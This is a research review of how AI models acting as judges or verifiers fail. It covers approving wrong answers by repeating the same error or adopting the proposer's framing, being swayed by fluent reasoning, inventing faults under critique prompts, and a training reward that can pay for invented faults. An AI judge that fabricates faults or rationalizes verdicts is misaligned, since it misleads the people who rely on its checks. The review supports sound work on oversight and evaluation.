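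The amount of text seems to have affected which answer the three models chose. When they read summaries of roughly equal length, they chose the later answer in only 69.8% and 61.7% of cases. A judge may therefore treat a long argument as a sign that the conclusion is right, whoever wrote it. With the summaries, the models' accuracy rose slightly on MuSR, from 47% to 50%, but fell on MMLU-Pro, from 73% to 65%.

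### Solving the problem again without seeing the answer

Hiding the first answer is the most direct way to tell whether a judge is defending that answer or repeating a mistake, because it can't defend an answer it can't see. *Verification Mirage* did this by having each model solve the question again from the image alone. When a model's first answer was wrong, its new answer was the same or compatible with the same error in 79.0% of cases. In a sample of 1,503 wrong answers, only 8.3% of the new attempts were correct.

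The model also used its new attempts to judge its first answers, accepting a first answer if it matched the second. This raised the false acceptance rate on all five datasets, by 10 to 27 percentage points compared with asking the model whether the answer was correct. So these judges were stricter when they saw the answer than when they only checked whether their two answers matched. This is strong evidence that repeated mistakes explain most of the false approvals in this setting.

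More rounds of checking didn't solve the problem. In one experiment, the model received the judge's verdict and explanation and answered again, for up to five rounds. Depending on the dataset, 67 to 96% of the answers that were wrong at the start ended up wrong and approved, and only 1.5 to 5.9% became correct. The judges in these experiments gave a verdict first and a short explanation afterwards, so the results don't show the effect of reasoning at length before the verdict.

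Missing knowledge can't explain every error, because the same models caught more of their mistakes when the researchers changed the checking procedure. In their method, MirageCheck, the model solves the question again without seeing its first answer. It then turns the disagreement between the two answers into a neutral question about the image, such as which side a finding is on. It responds to that question without seeing either earlier answer, then decides which one the observation supports.

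This lowered the average false acceptance rate from 71% to 40% and raised balanced accuracy from about 55% to 61%. Much of the change came from the judges becoming stricter, since they also accepted fewer of the correct answers, about 62% instead of 81%. But they also became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, as d′ rose from about 0.3 to 0.6.

The model also accepted 3 percentage points more of the wrong answers when it could see both answers while examining the image. Seeing the answers can therefore influence what a judge observes, although repeated mistakes had a much larger effect.

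### Why outside models help more than extra copies

Shen and Yao explain the limits of asking the same model again with a quantity they call the truth margin:

Δ = p − κ(1 − p)

Here *p* is the average chance that a vote is correct, and κ is the share of wrong votes that go to the most popular wrong answer. The margin is the right answer's expected share of the vote minus that of the most popular wrong answer. Adding independent votes makes the right answer more likely to win if the margin is positive, and the wrong answer more likely to win if it is negative.

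Suppose a model is right 40% of the time on a question (*p* = 0.40). If half of its wrong votes go to one answer (κ = 0.50), the correct answer's margin over it is 0.40 − 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.10, and voting helps. If 80% do, the margin is −0.08, and voting converges on the wrong answer. More votes from the same model can't change the sign of the margin because they change neither *p* nor κ, which is the same limit as in the bias-variance account. Votes from other models can change it if those models are right more often or make different mistakes.

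The formula also describes the effect of showing voters an answer first. If they see a wrong answer and copy it with probability γ, the margin between the right answer and that wrong one becomes

(1 − γ)Δ − γ

If the margin is 0.10, copying a wrong answer 10% of the time makes the margin negative. Copying a right answer would raise the margin in the same way, so hiding the answer helps on average only if the answer is less reliable than the voters.

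Shen and Yao applied this to the questions on which a model's intermediate and final answers differed, about 17% of the total. They had DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o mini solve these questions without seeing either answer, and let their votes decide. Average accuracy over seven tests rose from 70.8% to 73.8% for Qwen3-4B and from 72.5% to 75.0% for Qwen3-8B. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, Qwen3-4B rose from 59% to 66%.

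Some of this gain probably came from the outside models being stronger. With an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the gains were smaller, at 2.5 points on MuSR and 1.1 on MMLU-Pro.

Shen and Yao also replaced the outside models with three fresh copies of Qwen3-8B, which were not shown the earlier answers either. On the disputed MuSiQue questions, the copies reached the right answer 24.5% of the time, compared with 54.7% for the outside models. On MuSR, the results were closer, at 51.2% and 55.8%. The comparison disadvantages the copies because the researchers had selected questions that Qwen3-8B answered inconsistently. But neither panel had an answer to defend, so the gap must come from differences in the models' knowledge and typical mistakes.

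## What judges write when they approve a wrong answer

Statistics on wrong approvals don't show whether the judge defended the answer or never tested it, so some researchers have also read the judges' reasoning. If a judge rationalizes its approval, it should defend the answer in its reasoning, for example with an invented fact or a false step that leads to the verdict. This is an argued error. In a careless error, the judge instead skips a check that would have exposed the fault.

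### Four ways of reaching a verdict

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker models judge stronger models' solutions to 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. In an ARC puzzle, the solver sees pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In some formats, the proposer (the model that wrote the solution) also argued for its answer, and in some a critic gave the judge a second opinion.

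The researchers sorted the judges' reasoning into four modes.

| Mode | What the judge does |
|---|---|
| Verification | Does its own work, such as tracing the code, building a counterexample or solving the problem again |
| Shortcut | Repeats a participant's claim as if that were a check, or gives a verdict with almost nothing behind it |
| Frame inheritance | Takes over the proposer's rule or view of the problem and checks the answer against that, not against the problem itself |
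| Rationalization | Constructs a plausible argument for approving a wrong answer or rejecting a correct one |

Claude Opus filled in a questionnaire for each transcript it read, which asked, for example, whether the judge had made its own derivation. It read all the ARC transcripts and, for code, about 20 from each of four groups (right and wrong approvals, and right and wrong rejections). One transcript could show several behaviours. The list of behaviours grew during the work and Claude Opus did not reread earlier transcripts, so the rarer ones may be slightly undercounted.

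### Careless approvals and argued rejections

On ARC, 89 to 100% of the wrong approvals showed frame inheritance, depending on the judge and the format. In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 approved a grid with 165 wrong cells. The proposer had described the output as four quarters, two copies of the input and two mirror images. The judge confirmed row by row that one quarter matched the input, a match the proposer had already checked. It never tested the description on a training example of the same size, where the description fails.

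On code, the two weakest judges, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, took shortcuts in 92 to 100% of their wrong approvals, mostly by restating what the proposer had claimed. Qwen3.5-35B showed frame inheritance in 9 to 51% of its wrong approvals. In 35 to 70% of their wrong approvals on code, the judges ran only the test cases that a participant had supplied.

Careless reasoning can look thorough. One program had to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. It accepted any total of at least *n*, although the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. The judge, Qwen3.5-35B, traced the three examples from the problem statement and one trivial case, went through a list of properties and approved the program. Testing it with three nodes and a total of 3 would have exposed the fault.

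Judges argued at length when they wrongly rejected an answer, but not when they wrongly approved one. Claude Opus found rationalization in 67 to 100% of the wrongful rejections, depending on the judge, and in more than 75% for every judge except Qwen3-4B. For example, Qwen3.5-35B rejected a correct program, claiming that one line would overwrite the end of a list whenever an index was −1. The line directly above it rules that case out. The judge then traced the same example twice and got two different outputs, neither of which the program produces.

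This is evidence against the hypothesis that judges use reasoning to build a case for approval. If they did, the elaborate false arguments should appear mainly in wrong approvals, but here they appeared mainly in wrong rejections. These judges seem to have approved by default when they had not found a fault. Longer reasoning should then reduce wrong approvals if the judge uses it for new tests, as seems to happen in maths and code, but not if the judge repeats the proposer's tests. Elasky and colleagues therefore suggest making judges compare the proposer's view of the problem with a rival one, which they think addresses the failure more directly than longer deliberation.

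But part of the contrast comes from the instructions. The judge needed a specific input and a trace showing the wrong output to reject a program, but only had to confirm that the program worked on one non-trivial example to approve it. A judge that followed these rules could approve a faulty program without stating anything false, but could reject a correct one only by producing a false trace.

The label "rationalization" is also broader here than in the hypothesis. It covers any constructed argument for a wrong verdict, including a mistake by a judge that had no initial leaning. For example, a judge that derives a slightly wrong rule on ARC and rejects the correct grid gets this label, even though it may have reached its verdict only by applying the rule.

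Frame inheritance is hard to classify as either rationalizing or looking for faults. The judge does check something, but it assumes the proposer's rule is true while checking, much like the people in Koehler's account. It can therefore approve a wrong answer without inventing anything.

Judges also took shortcuts when they were right. When a critic had given its view, GPT-OSS-20B did its own checking in only 16 to 31% of its correct verdicts. Some of the Qwen judges' errors combined shortcuts with rationalization. ARC provided much less evidence about rejections than about approvals. The reported percentages work out to 156 wrong approvals and 44 wrongful rejections across all formats, and 38 of those 44 rejections came from the format in which the judge saw only the answer.

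### Reading the candidate's reasoning

If judges tend to adopt the proposer's view of a problem, they should approve more when they can read the proposer's reasoning. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) tested this in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* by showing ten judges an answer either alone or with the reasoning that produced it. The judges replied only "certain" or "uncertain" and wrote no reasoning of their own, so the experiment does not test longer deliberation.

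The table covers 500 factual questions, of which Qwen3-8B answered 23.2% correctly. Tu and colleagues report errors as shares of all answers, so the table converts them into H, F and d′.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted (F): answer only | With reasoning | Correct answers accepted (H): answer only | With reasoning | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 84% | 96% | 1.02 → 0.65 |
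| Llama 3.1 70B | 58% | 74% | 94% | 94% | 1.35 → 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 89% | 83% | 1.73 → 1.51 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 91% | 75% | 1.49 → 1.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 91% | 56% | 1.88 → 1.59 |

When they saw the reasoning, the weak judges, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 70B, accepted more wrong answers and became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The strong judges, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, accepted far fewer wrong answers than they had without it. Tu and colleagues infer from this that strong judges can partly use the reasoning as evidence, but both models also rejected many more correct answers. Claude's accuracy rose from 76% to 84% mainly because it became stricter on a set where most answers were wrong. Its d′, which measures how well a judge tells right answers from wrong ones, fell, and DeepSeek's hardly changed.

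Approving more readily makes a judge more accurate when most answers are right. Qwen3-8B solved 94% of a set of school maths problems, and seeing the reasoning raised its accuracy as a judge on them from 75% to 95%, because it stopped rejecting correct answers.

The strong judges accepted far more wrong answers when they saw reasoning written by DeepSeek-V3.1. On factual questions, GPT-4o accepted 87% of the wrong answers with this reasoning, compared with 17% when it saw only the answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 12% to 63%, although it accepted fewer of the correct answers. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's reasoning looks plausible and well organised even when it is wrong. A judge's skill at spotting weak reasoning from a small model is therefore a poor guide to how it will treat polished reasoning from a large one.

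Judges that did write reasoning showed a similar result on the ARC puzzles. When Opus 4.6 argued for its answers instead of only presenting them, Opus 4.5 accepted 33 of 47 wrong answers, up from 19, and rejected only 3 of 72 correct ones, down from 25. H − F stayed at about 0.25, so by that measure the arguments made the judge more likely to approve but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge did get better at this as measured by d′, which rose from about 0.6 to 1.2.

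Tu and colleagues tested which features of the reasoning matter by inserting four true but irrelevant statements into it, such as the length of the Earth's orbit in days. This interrupted the flow without adding errors. In another version, they made some or all of the statements false. The table shows the share of all answers that each judge approved, when 44.8% were correct.

| Judge | Original reasoning | True statements at the start | True statements at the end | False statements at the start |
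|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.0% | 61.0% | 86.0% | 47.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.2% | 92.8% | 95.4% | 95.2% |
| GPT-4o | 48.6% | 18.4% | 39.2% | 23.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24.4% | 1.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% |

Interrupting the reasoning made almost every judge approve answers less often, particularly when the interruption came first. False statements usually lowered approval further, but GPT-4o approved slightly more answers with the false statements than with the true ones. Tu and colleagues conclude that judges respond to both fluency and factual accuracy.

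The inserted statements had no bearing on the answers, so these reactions are not good fault-finding. GPT-4o approved so few answers after the true statements that it must have rejected at least 59% of the correct ones, and DeepSeek at least 98%. The judges seem to have inferred correctness from the quality of the text. That would make them lenient towards fluent mistakes and harsh towards clumsy but correct work, even if they never constructed a defence of either.

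### Do the written reasons fit the verdict?

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) examined reasons that judges gave for their verdicts. Twelve judges compared pairs of responses in seven languages on criteria such as truthfulness and relevance. In some conditions, the judges had to explain each preference before stating it. The researchers then showed people 390 of these explanations, without the instruction or the responses, and asked which response each explanation favoured.

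When the judge's verdict was wrong, readers inferred that verdict from 87% of the explanations and the correct one from only 2%. In most of the remaining cases, they could not tell which verdict the explanation supported. An automatic measure, applied to far more explanations, classified 65.8% of those for wrong verdicts as supporting the judge's choice, but it missed some that people recognised. A verdict counts as wrong here if it differed from a human annotator's preference. Each comparison had only one annotator, so some of these verdicts may have been defensible.

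An honest judge that misunderstands a response will also write reasons for its mistaken verdict, so the 87% does not measure rationalization. It does show that checking whether an explanation fits its verdict will catch very few errors. It also means that these judges rarely contradicted their own stated reasons, whereas some judges did so after reading an expert's false note.

Judges that reached wrong verdicts had often focused on different things than people did. By an automatic measure of overlap, their explanations covered 21 to 23% of the reasons people had given, compared with 36 to 39% for explanations of correct verdicts.

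Judges wrote about 65 words per explanation when they assessed each criterion separately and 33 when they assessed all five together, but the longer explanations agreed with the human preference slightly less often (49.6% against 52.0%). This is only weak evidence about deliberation, because splitting up the criteria changed more than the length.

A judge can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave seven judges pairs of answers in which one contained a planted error, such as an invented fact or a missing condition. The judges picked the better answer and explained their choice in a few sentences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then checked 100 explanations of correct verdicts from each judge and classified 622 of the 700 (89%) as identifying the planted error.

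One reviewer read all 78 explanations that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had rejected and thought 10 of them did identify the error. Counting those 10, about 90% of the correct verdicts came with the right reason. The reviewer agreed with Claude on all 42 accepted explanations in the sample, but could see Claude's decisions, which may have increased the agreement.

So most correct verdicts came with a sign of real fault-finding, at least when a correct answer was available for comparison. A judge that sees a single answer has no such comparison and may have more trouble detecting a missing condition. On a harder set of questions, the share of correct verdicts with the right reason ranged from 44% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 92% for Claude Haiku 4.5. But Li and colleagues had so few explanations per judge that Gemini's true figure could be anywhere from 11% to 78%.

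### What the text leaves open

A judge's written reasons may not have produced its verdict. The judge may have settled on approval before writing a check that looks sound, as the experiments with probes suggest, or it may have detected a fault without mentioning it. Elasky and colleagues' records for GPT-OSS-20B include only the reasoning that the company hosting the model returned, so some verdicts that look like shortcuts may have followed checks missing from the records.

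The coding also has weaknesses because models did much of it, and models can judge poorly when the question is too general. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three judges rated explanations of why someone's request had been denied. When asked whether the reasons were correct, they gave 84 to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5, and these ratings were barely better than guessing at identifying the faithful ones. One judge did very well on a more concrete question, whether changing the facts named in the explanation would get the request allowed. Checking whether an explanation names a particular planted error is similarly concrete, but deciding whether an argument is a rationalization takes much more interpretation. Tapwal and colleagues also acknowledge that their measures of fabricated explanations depend on the scoring tools they chose.

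Elasky and colleagues appear to have mislabeled one of their examples. GPT-OSS-20B approved a faulty program and wrote that the program printed 1 when the input was 0. They describe this as an invented check because, they say, the program has no special case for 0. But the submitted code, included in the paper's full transcript, does test for 0 and print 1. The judge described this line accurately. Its approval was still wrong, since the program failed the hidden tests, but the fault must lie elsewhere in the code.

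No person had checked a sample of Claude Opus's labels. Elasky and colleagues argue that large differences between judges or formats are still reliable, because a constant bias in the labels would affect both sides equally. This argument works for comparing one judge's wrong approvals with another's, but less well for comparing wrong approvals with wrongful rejections, because Claude Opus used a different questionnaire for each.

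## Asking for faults compared with asking whether the answer is correct

If judges approve answers by default when they have not found a fault, an obvious remedy is to ask them to find one. Suppose a problem asks for the price of a $40 shirt after a 25% discount and then a further 10% off the reduced price. The candidate answer adds the discounts, takes 35% off $40, and concludes that the shirt costs $26. The correct price is $27, because the second discount applies to $30.

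| Verify prompt | Critique prompt |
|---|---|
| Here is a problem and a proposed solution. Is the solution correct? Answer yes or no. | Here is a problem and a proposed solution. What is wrong with the solution? |

A judge with the verify prompt may confirm that 35% of $40 is $14 and that $40 minus $14 is $26, then approve the solution. The critique prompt makes it look for a step that fails, and the only such step is adding the discounts. But if a judge gets the critique prompt with a correct solution and takes it literally, it has to invent a fault, such as ignoring sales tax. People who explain only the alternative to a belief have a similar problem.

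A fair test of a critique prompt needs correct answers as well as wrong ones, to show whether the prompt makes the judge better at telling them apart (a higher d′) or only stricter. Few researchers compare asking for faults with asking whether the answer is correct while keeping everything else the same. Most also ask for reasons or repairs, name the faults to look for, or change what the judge does beforehand.

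### Code reviewers that must explain and repair

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models a task description and a Python program and asked whether the program met the description. The models could not run the code. The tasks, over 700 in total, came from three collections, HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. Each task had one correct program and one with a known bug.

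The researchers used three prompts. The shortest asked only for a yes or no, and the next also asked for a brief reason. The full prompt asked for a yes or no and, if the answer was no, an explanation and a corrected program.

GPT-4o changed the most. On HumanEval, it wrongly rejected 26.2% of correct programs with the shortest prompt, 58.5% when it also had to give a reason, and 73.2% with the full prompt. Its false acceptances fell from 2.4% to zero. Compared with the shortest prompt, the full prompt produced 4 fewer false acceptances and 77 more false rejections.

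The table compares the shortest prompt with the full one on MBPP, the largest collection. The d′ and c values are calculated from the error rates Jin and Chen report.

| Judge | Correct programs accepted (H) | Faulty programs accepted (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64% → 12% | 3.7% → about 0% | 2.15 → – | 0.71 → – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65% → 60% | 10.3% → 7.7% | 1.66 → 1.69 | 0.44 → 0.58 |
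| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% → 38% | 6.6% → 5.4% | 1.29 → 1.29 | 0.86 → 0.96 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 39% → 26% | 5.3% → 4.3% | 1.34 → 1.06 | 0.95 → 1.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% → 12% | 3.6% → 1.9% | 1.14 → 0.89 | 1.24 → 1.63 |

The full prompt moved Gemini's and Claude's thresholds towards rejection without changing how well they told correct programs from faulty ones. Mistral and Llama also became worse at telling them apart. For GPT-4o, d′ can't be calculated because F reached zero, but balanced accuracy fell from about 80% to 56%. Claude's d′ rose on HumanEval from about 2.6 to 2.9, but that rise depends on Claude accepting one faulty program instead of four.

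Asking for a reason but not a repair made GPT-4o and Llama much stricter, hardly changed Gemini, and made Mistral more lenient.

All five models leaned towards rejection even with the shortest prompt, whereas several of the judges in Li's study accepted most of the failed software repairs. The descriptions may be partly responsible for the models' leaning. Jin and Chen acknowledge that a description can allow several readings and that the reference program may follow only one of them, so some of the rejections counted as false are debatable.

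### Explanations that come after the verdict

The full prompt asked for the verdict first, so the explanation written afterwards cannot have influenced it. The models became stricter because they had been told that a rejection would need an explanation and a repair. These results therefore don't show that more reasoning makes a judge invent faults.

After wrongly rejecting a program, GPT-4o usually rationalized the rejection in its explanation. Jin and Chen had GPT-4o check whether each explanation supported its verdict. With the full prompt on HumanEval, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 120 programs, and only 17 of its own explanations contradicted the verdict or were too vague to support it. In at least 103 explanations, it therefore argued that a correct program was faulty.

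Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 explanations of false rejections from all five models. Nearly half (48.2%) claimed that the program's logic was wrong, often without giving an input that would make it fail. Another 14.1% cited a requirement that was not in the description. Mistakes at a boundary, such as "less than" where "at most" was needed, were claimed in 13.2%, and 11.7% were based on a misreading of the description. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

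A model may correctly reject a faulty program for a fault it doesn't have. When the models rightly rejected a faulty program, their explanations gave the right type of bug in only 38 to 75% of cases, depending on the model and collection. They described the symptom correctly in more than 90% of cases, but the symptom was often just that the program would produce wrong output. That is true of most faulty programs, so a judge that objected to everything would also score well on this measure.

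### Checking whether a reported fault is real

Testing a judge's proposed repair can show that the fault was invented, because a correct program works just as well without the repair. Jin and Chen built a filter that does this. When a judge rejects a program and supplies a repair, the filter runs both versions on the collection's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o wrote from the description.

- If both versions pass and behave alike, the repair was unnecessary and the filter changes the verdict to acceptance.
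- If the original passes and the repair fails, the filter also accepts the original.
- If the original fails and the repair passes, the rejection stands.
- If both fail, the filter goes back to the collection's own tests and lets the judge reconsider up to twice.

Averaged over the five models, false rejections fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. False acceptances rose by at most 2.5 percentage points for any model. The filter had a large advantage, however, because it used the tests that come with each collection. Someone who has a good set of tests can run them on the program and hardly needs a judge. The experiment shows that running code settles disputes that arguing about it does not, but the result is less useful where no tests exist.

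Mathematical proofs written in ordinary language have no tests to run. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, met the problem of invented faults while training a judge of such proofs. The judge had to summarise any faults and give the proof a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Human experts had already scored the training proofs. If the expert's score is s and the judge's is s′, the judge earned

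reward = R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|)

where R_format is 1 if the response has the required layout and 0 otherwise. Nothing in this formula depends on the faults themselves. A judge that gives a worthless proof a score of 0 because of a mistake the proof does not contain earns the full reward of 1, the same as a judge that found the real mistake. Training of this kind can therefore reward a judge for inventing faults as long as it does so in the right proofs.

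Shao and colleagues added a second check, which they call meta-verification. Experts rated how well the judge's criticisms held up, and the researchers trained another model on these ratings. This model reads the problem, the proof and the criticism, then rates whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. They multiplied its rating, R_meta, into the reward:

reward = R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta

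Now a judge that rejects a bad proof for an imaginary reason gets no reward if the second model gives its criticism a 0. On held-out proofs, the average rating of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the judge's scores stayed as accurate as before. The ratings came from the same model that had supplied the training reward, so they may overstate the improvement. Because the accuracy stayed the same, a measure based only on verdicts would have missed the change in the criticisms.

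The second check also makes it safer to look for faults many times. Suppose a judge invents a fault in a sound proof in 1% of its attempts and finds the real fault in a flawed proof in 5% of them, independently each time. After 50 attempts, it has objected to 92% of the flawed proofs but also to 39% of the sound ones. If a second check confirms 90% of real faults and only 10% of invented ones, the judge ends up with confirmed objections to 90% of the flawed proofs and 5% of the sound ones.

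Shao and colleagues used this principle to label new proofs automatically. They generated many criticisms of each proof and ran several checks on each criticism that reported a fault. A criticism counted only if most of the checks confirmed it. They gave a proof the lowest reported score if enough criticisms with that score were confirmed, and full marks if no criticism was confirmed. They discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. This procedure replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and they report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

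They argue that checking a stated fault is easier than finding one, which is plausible because the criticism shows where to look. But the second check cannot catch a fault that no criticism mentions. It raises H by removing unjustified objections, and it lowers F only if the judge searches harder for faults because those objections will be removed.

### Naming the faults to look for

A critique prompt can also specify which kinds of fault to look for. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this on reasoning about moral questions with images. They planted one error in each otherwise sound argument, either an omission (a missing step that the conclusion needs), a contradiction or an invented detail. They then tried three prompts for the judge. A generic prompt asked whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. A second defined the three kinds of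 error and asked which, if any, was present. A third also told the judge to check for a missing premise.

| Prompt | Sound arguments faulted | Omissions found | Contradictions found | Invented details found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 20% | 31% | 75% | 82% |
| With definitions | 20% | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| Aimed at omissions | 50% | 90% | 82% | 80% |

Adding the definitions helped the judge find far more errors of every kind without faulting more of the sound arguments, and raised its d′ for omissions from about 0.35 to 1.65. Aiming the prompt at omissions raised the share it found by 11 points, but also raised false alarms by 30 points. This lowered d′ to about 1.28 and moved c from around zero to 0.64, a large shift towards rejecting arguments. The judge also missed more contradictions and invented details, perhaps because it mistook them for omissions.

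The gain from definitions is probably smaller in practice. Park and colleagues screened the arguments with a model given the same definitions, which may have removed cases that the definitions handle badly. Whoever writes the prompt also has to know beforehand which faults are likely, but as Park and colleagues note, the errors that most need checking may be ones nobody expected.

Telling a judge how many faults to find is riskier than just asking it to find faults. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, had six models proofread 123 short passages by learners of English, each with three to seven errors. One prompt asked, "Does this text have errors?" Another stated that the text had errors and told the model to find them. The two prompts differ in much the same way as a verify prompt and a critique prompt. This change alone had little effect.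 Only GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 reported significantly more errors, about 0.6 more per passage.

Stating the number of errors had a much larger effect. Yang told the models that a passage contained either two more errors than it did or two fewer. The four GPT and Claude models reported 3.3 to 3.7 more errors when given the higher number than when given the lower one, out of a possible difference of 4. For two Gemini models, the difference was only 0.1 to 0.2, though they also tended to report too few errors whatever the prompt.

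The additional errors that models reported were often not in the text. In a passage with four errors, GPT-4o found one when it was not told how many to look for. When told there were six, it reported the same error and five unsupported ones, including four nonexistent spaces before punctuation marks. Telling the models the true number of errors improved the match between reported and actual counts by 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, but improved the accuracy of their corrections by only 0.04. Every passage contained errors, so the experiment does not measure how often these prompts would make a model report errors in a text that has none.

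### Judging conservatively and solving first

A prompt may have to counteract an argument that accompanies a candidate answer. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* found that its judges rejected fewer wrong answers about images when they also saw an explanation. The explanations raised acceptance of correct answers nearly as much as of wrong ones. Depending on the type of explanation, c (the threshold for approval) moved towards approval by 0.39 to 0.45 on average, while d′ (the ability to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones) showed no clear change.

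The researchers then tried several prompts on ten of the judges, which were shown deliberately persuasive explanations. Of the two most effective prompts, one told the judge to decide conservatively and the other told it to answer the question itself before judging. The table gives averages over the ten judges, with approximate d′ and c values calculated from those averages.

| Condition | Wrong answers accepted (F) | Correct answers accepted (H) | d′ | c |
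|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation shown | 59.8% | 77.5% | 0.51 | −0.50 |
| Persuasive explanation | 75.6% | 88.7% | 0.52 | −0.95 |
| The same, judging conservatively | 69.6% | 85.7% | 0.55 | −0.79 |
| The same, solving first | 72.5% | 86.7% | 0.51 | −0.86 |

Both prompts partly reversed the threshold shift, but neither made the judges noticeably better at telling right answers from wrong ones. For example, the conservative instruction nearly doubled the share of wrong answers that Gemma 3-12B rejected, from 25.8% to 48.5%, but also raised its rejections of correct answers from 9.8% to 24.8%. Its d′, which measures how well it distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, was about 0.64 both with and without the instruction. Prompts that only warned the judges about explanations or persuasion had almost no effect on average.

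Solving first should help only a judge that can solve the problem, and the results for individual judges fit this. Of the ten judges, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered the most questions correctly, at 73.9% and 65.6%. When told to solve first, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 37.4% of wrong answers, up from 30.8%, while rejecting hardly any more correct ones. Flash-Lite rejected as many wrong answers as before but fewer correct ones. Gemma 3-27B, which answered only 40.6% of the questions correctly, rejected somewhat more of both and became slightly worse at telling them apart. These differences are small, and the researchers did not test them for significance.

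In a related test, six open-weight judges rated the answers from 0 (definitely incorrect) to 100 (definitely correct), either immediately or after reasoning step by step. When the judges saw no explanation with the answers, reasoning raised the average score for wrong answers from 55.5 to 61.9 and for correct answers from 68.5 to 74.6. The gap between the two hardly changed, so reasoning made these judges more generous but no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

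We would expect this pattern if reasoning builds a case for the answer. The judges were fairly weak, answering between 41 and 56% of the questions correctly themselves, and the pattern may not hold for judges that can work out the answer. Adding plain explanations to the answers raised the ratings of wrong answers by 14.1 points without reasoning and 11.5 points with it. Reasoning slightly weakened the explanations' influence, but the final ratings of wrong answers were still higher.

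### A better question without the facts

No prompt can make a judge find a fault that the available evidence does not reveal. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) studied a research assistant for the archive of the Pilsudski Institute in New York. Its search tool returned at most 20 documents and gave 20 as the number found, even when 4,772 matched. An assistant that told users the archive held 20 such documents was repeating the tool's count, so a judge that saw only the tool's output had no evidence of the error.

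Jeffries had two judges from other companies assess each of 46 false answers that agents had written after reading such output. He asked the judges either whether the evidence supported the answer or whether the answer was correct, and showed them either the tool's output alone or the output together with the missing facts. The table shows the share of false answers they accepted.

| Question | Tool output only | With the missing facts |
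|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 96% | 61% |
| Is the answer correct? | 98% | 0% |

Changing the question helped only once the judges had the facts. The effect was then large, though the 61% is partly a matter of definition, because an answer can be false and still be supported by what the tool reported. A judge asked only about support may therefore have good reason to accept a false answer.

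Jeffries used only wrong answers in this test. A judge that rejected everything would also have scored 0%, so the result cannot show whether the combination improved discrimination. The test also compared two verify prompts and did not include a critique prompt. Still, it limits what to expect from a critique prompt, because even a long search for errors in the tool's output will not reveal the 4,752 missing documents.

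### After an earlier repair

A judge's threshold for accepting a solution can change even when the question stays the same. Mazaheri and Mazaheri found that judges of maths solutions became more lenient after auditing and repairing a different solution.

The control for length replaced the audit and repair with an unrelated exchange of about the same length, in which the model restated a problem in its own words. This had little effect on two of the three models and made the third slightly stricter. Compared with this control, the audit and repair lowered false alarms about correct solutions by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points across the 15 combinations of model and wording, so the longer conversation does not explain the result.

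Another control kept the audit but had the model restate its findings instead of repairing the solution. Repair lowered false alarms more than restatement did in all 15 combinations, and significantly in 10. Most of the Qwen models' audits had ended in approval, so a model might also have been repeating an earlier verdict. To test this, the researchers included audits that had found a real error. If models were repeating themselves, these audits should have led to more objections, but Ministral-3-14B made even fewer false alarms after them. Different parts of the exchange mattered in different models, and Mazaheri and Mazaheri do not name a single cause.

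Their signs need converting before anyone compares them with others in this field. They count reporting an error as the "yes", so for them a higher c means a more lenient judge. Their hit rate is the share of wrong solutions the judge flags, 1 − F, and their false-alarm rate is the share of correct ones it flags, 1 − H. Because z(1 − x) = −z(x),

d′ = z(1 − F) − z(1 − H) = z(H) − z(F)

c (theirs) = −½[z(1 − F) + z(1 − H)] = ½[z(H) + z(F)]

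So d′ is the same under both conventions, and c only changes sign. The reported rise in c is a fall when approval counts as the "yes".

Being more lenient helped here because so many of the objections were unfounded. One of the researchers read 50 of Ministral's false alarms and judged 41 of them simply wrong. In one, the model agreed that five trees bearing six lemons each per year yield 300 lemons in ten years, but objected that the step handled its units inconsistently.

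By contrast, when Mazaheri and Mazaheri merely told the two Qwen models that a repair would come later, all 13 changes in d′ that remained significant after statistical correction were declines. Qwen3.6-27B's false-alarm rate was also about 3 points higher when it would have to repair only the solutions in which it reported an error than when it would have to repair every solution. Jin and Chen's full prompt made the repair conditional in the same way, and their judges also became stricter. A developer who wants both a verdict and a repair may get a better verdict by asking for it in a separate request that does not mention the repair.

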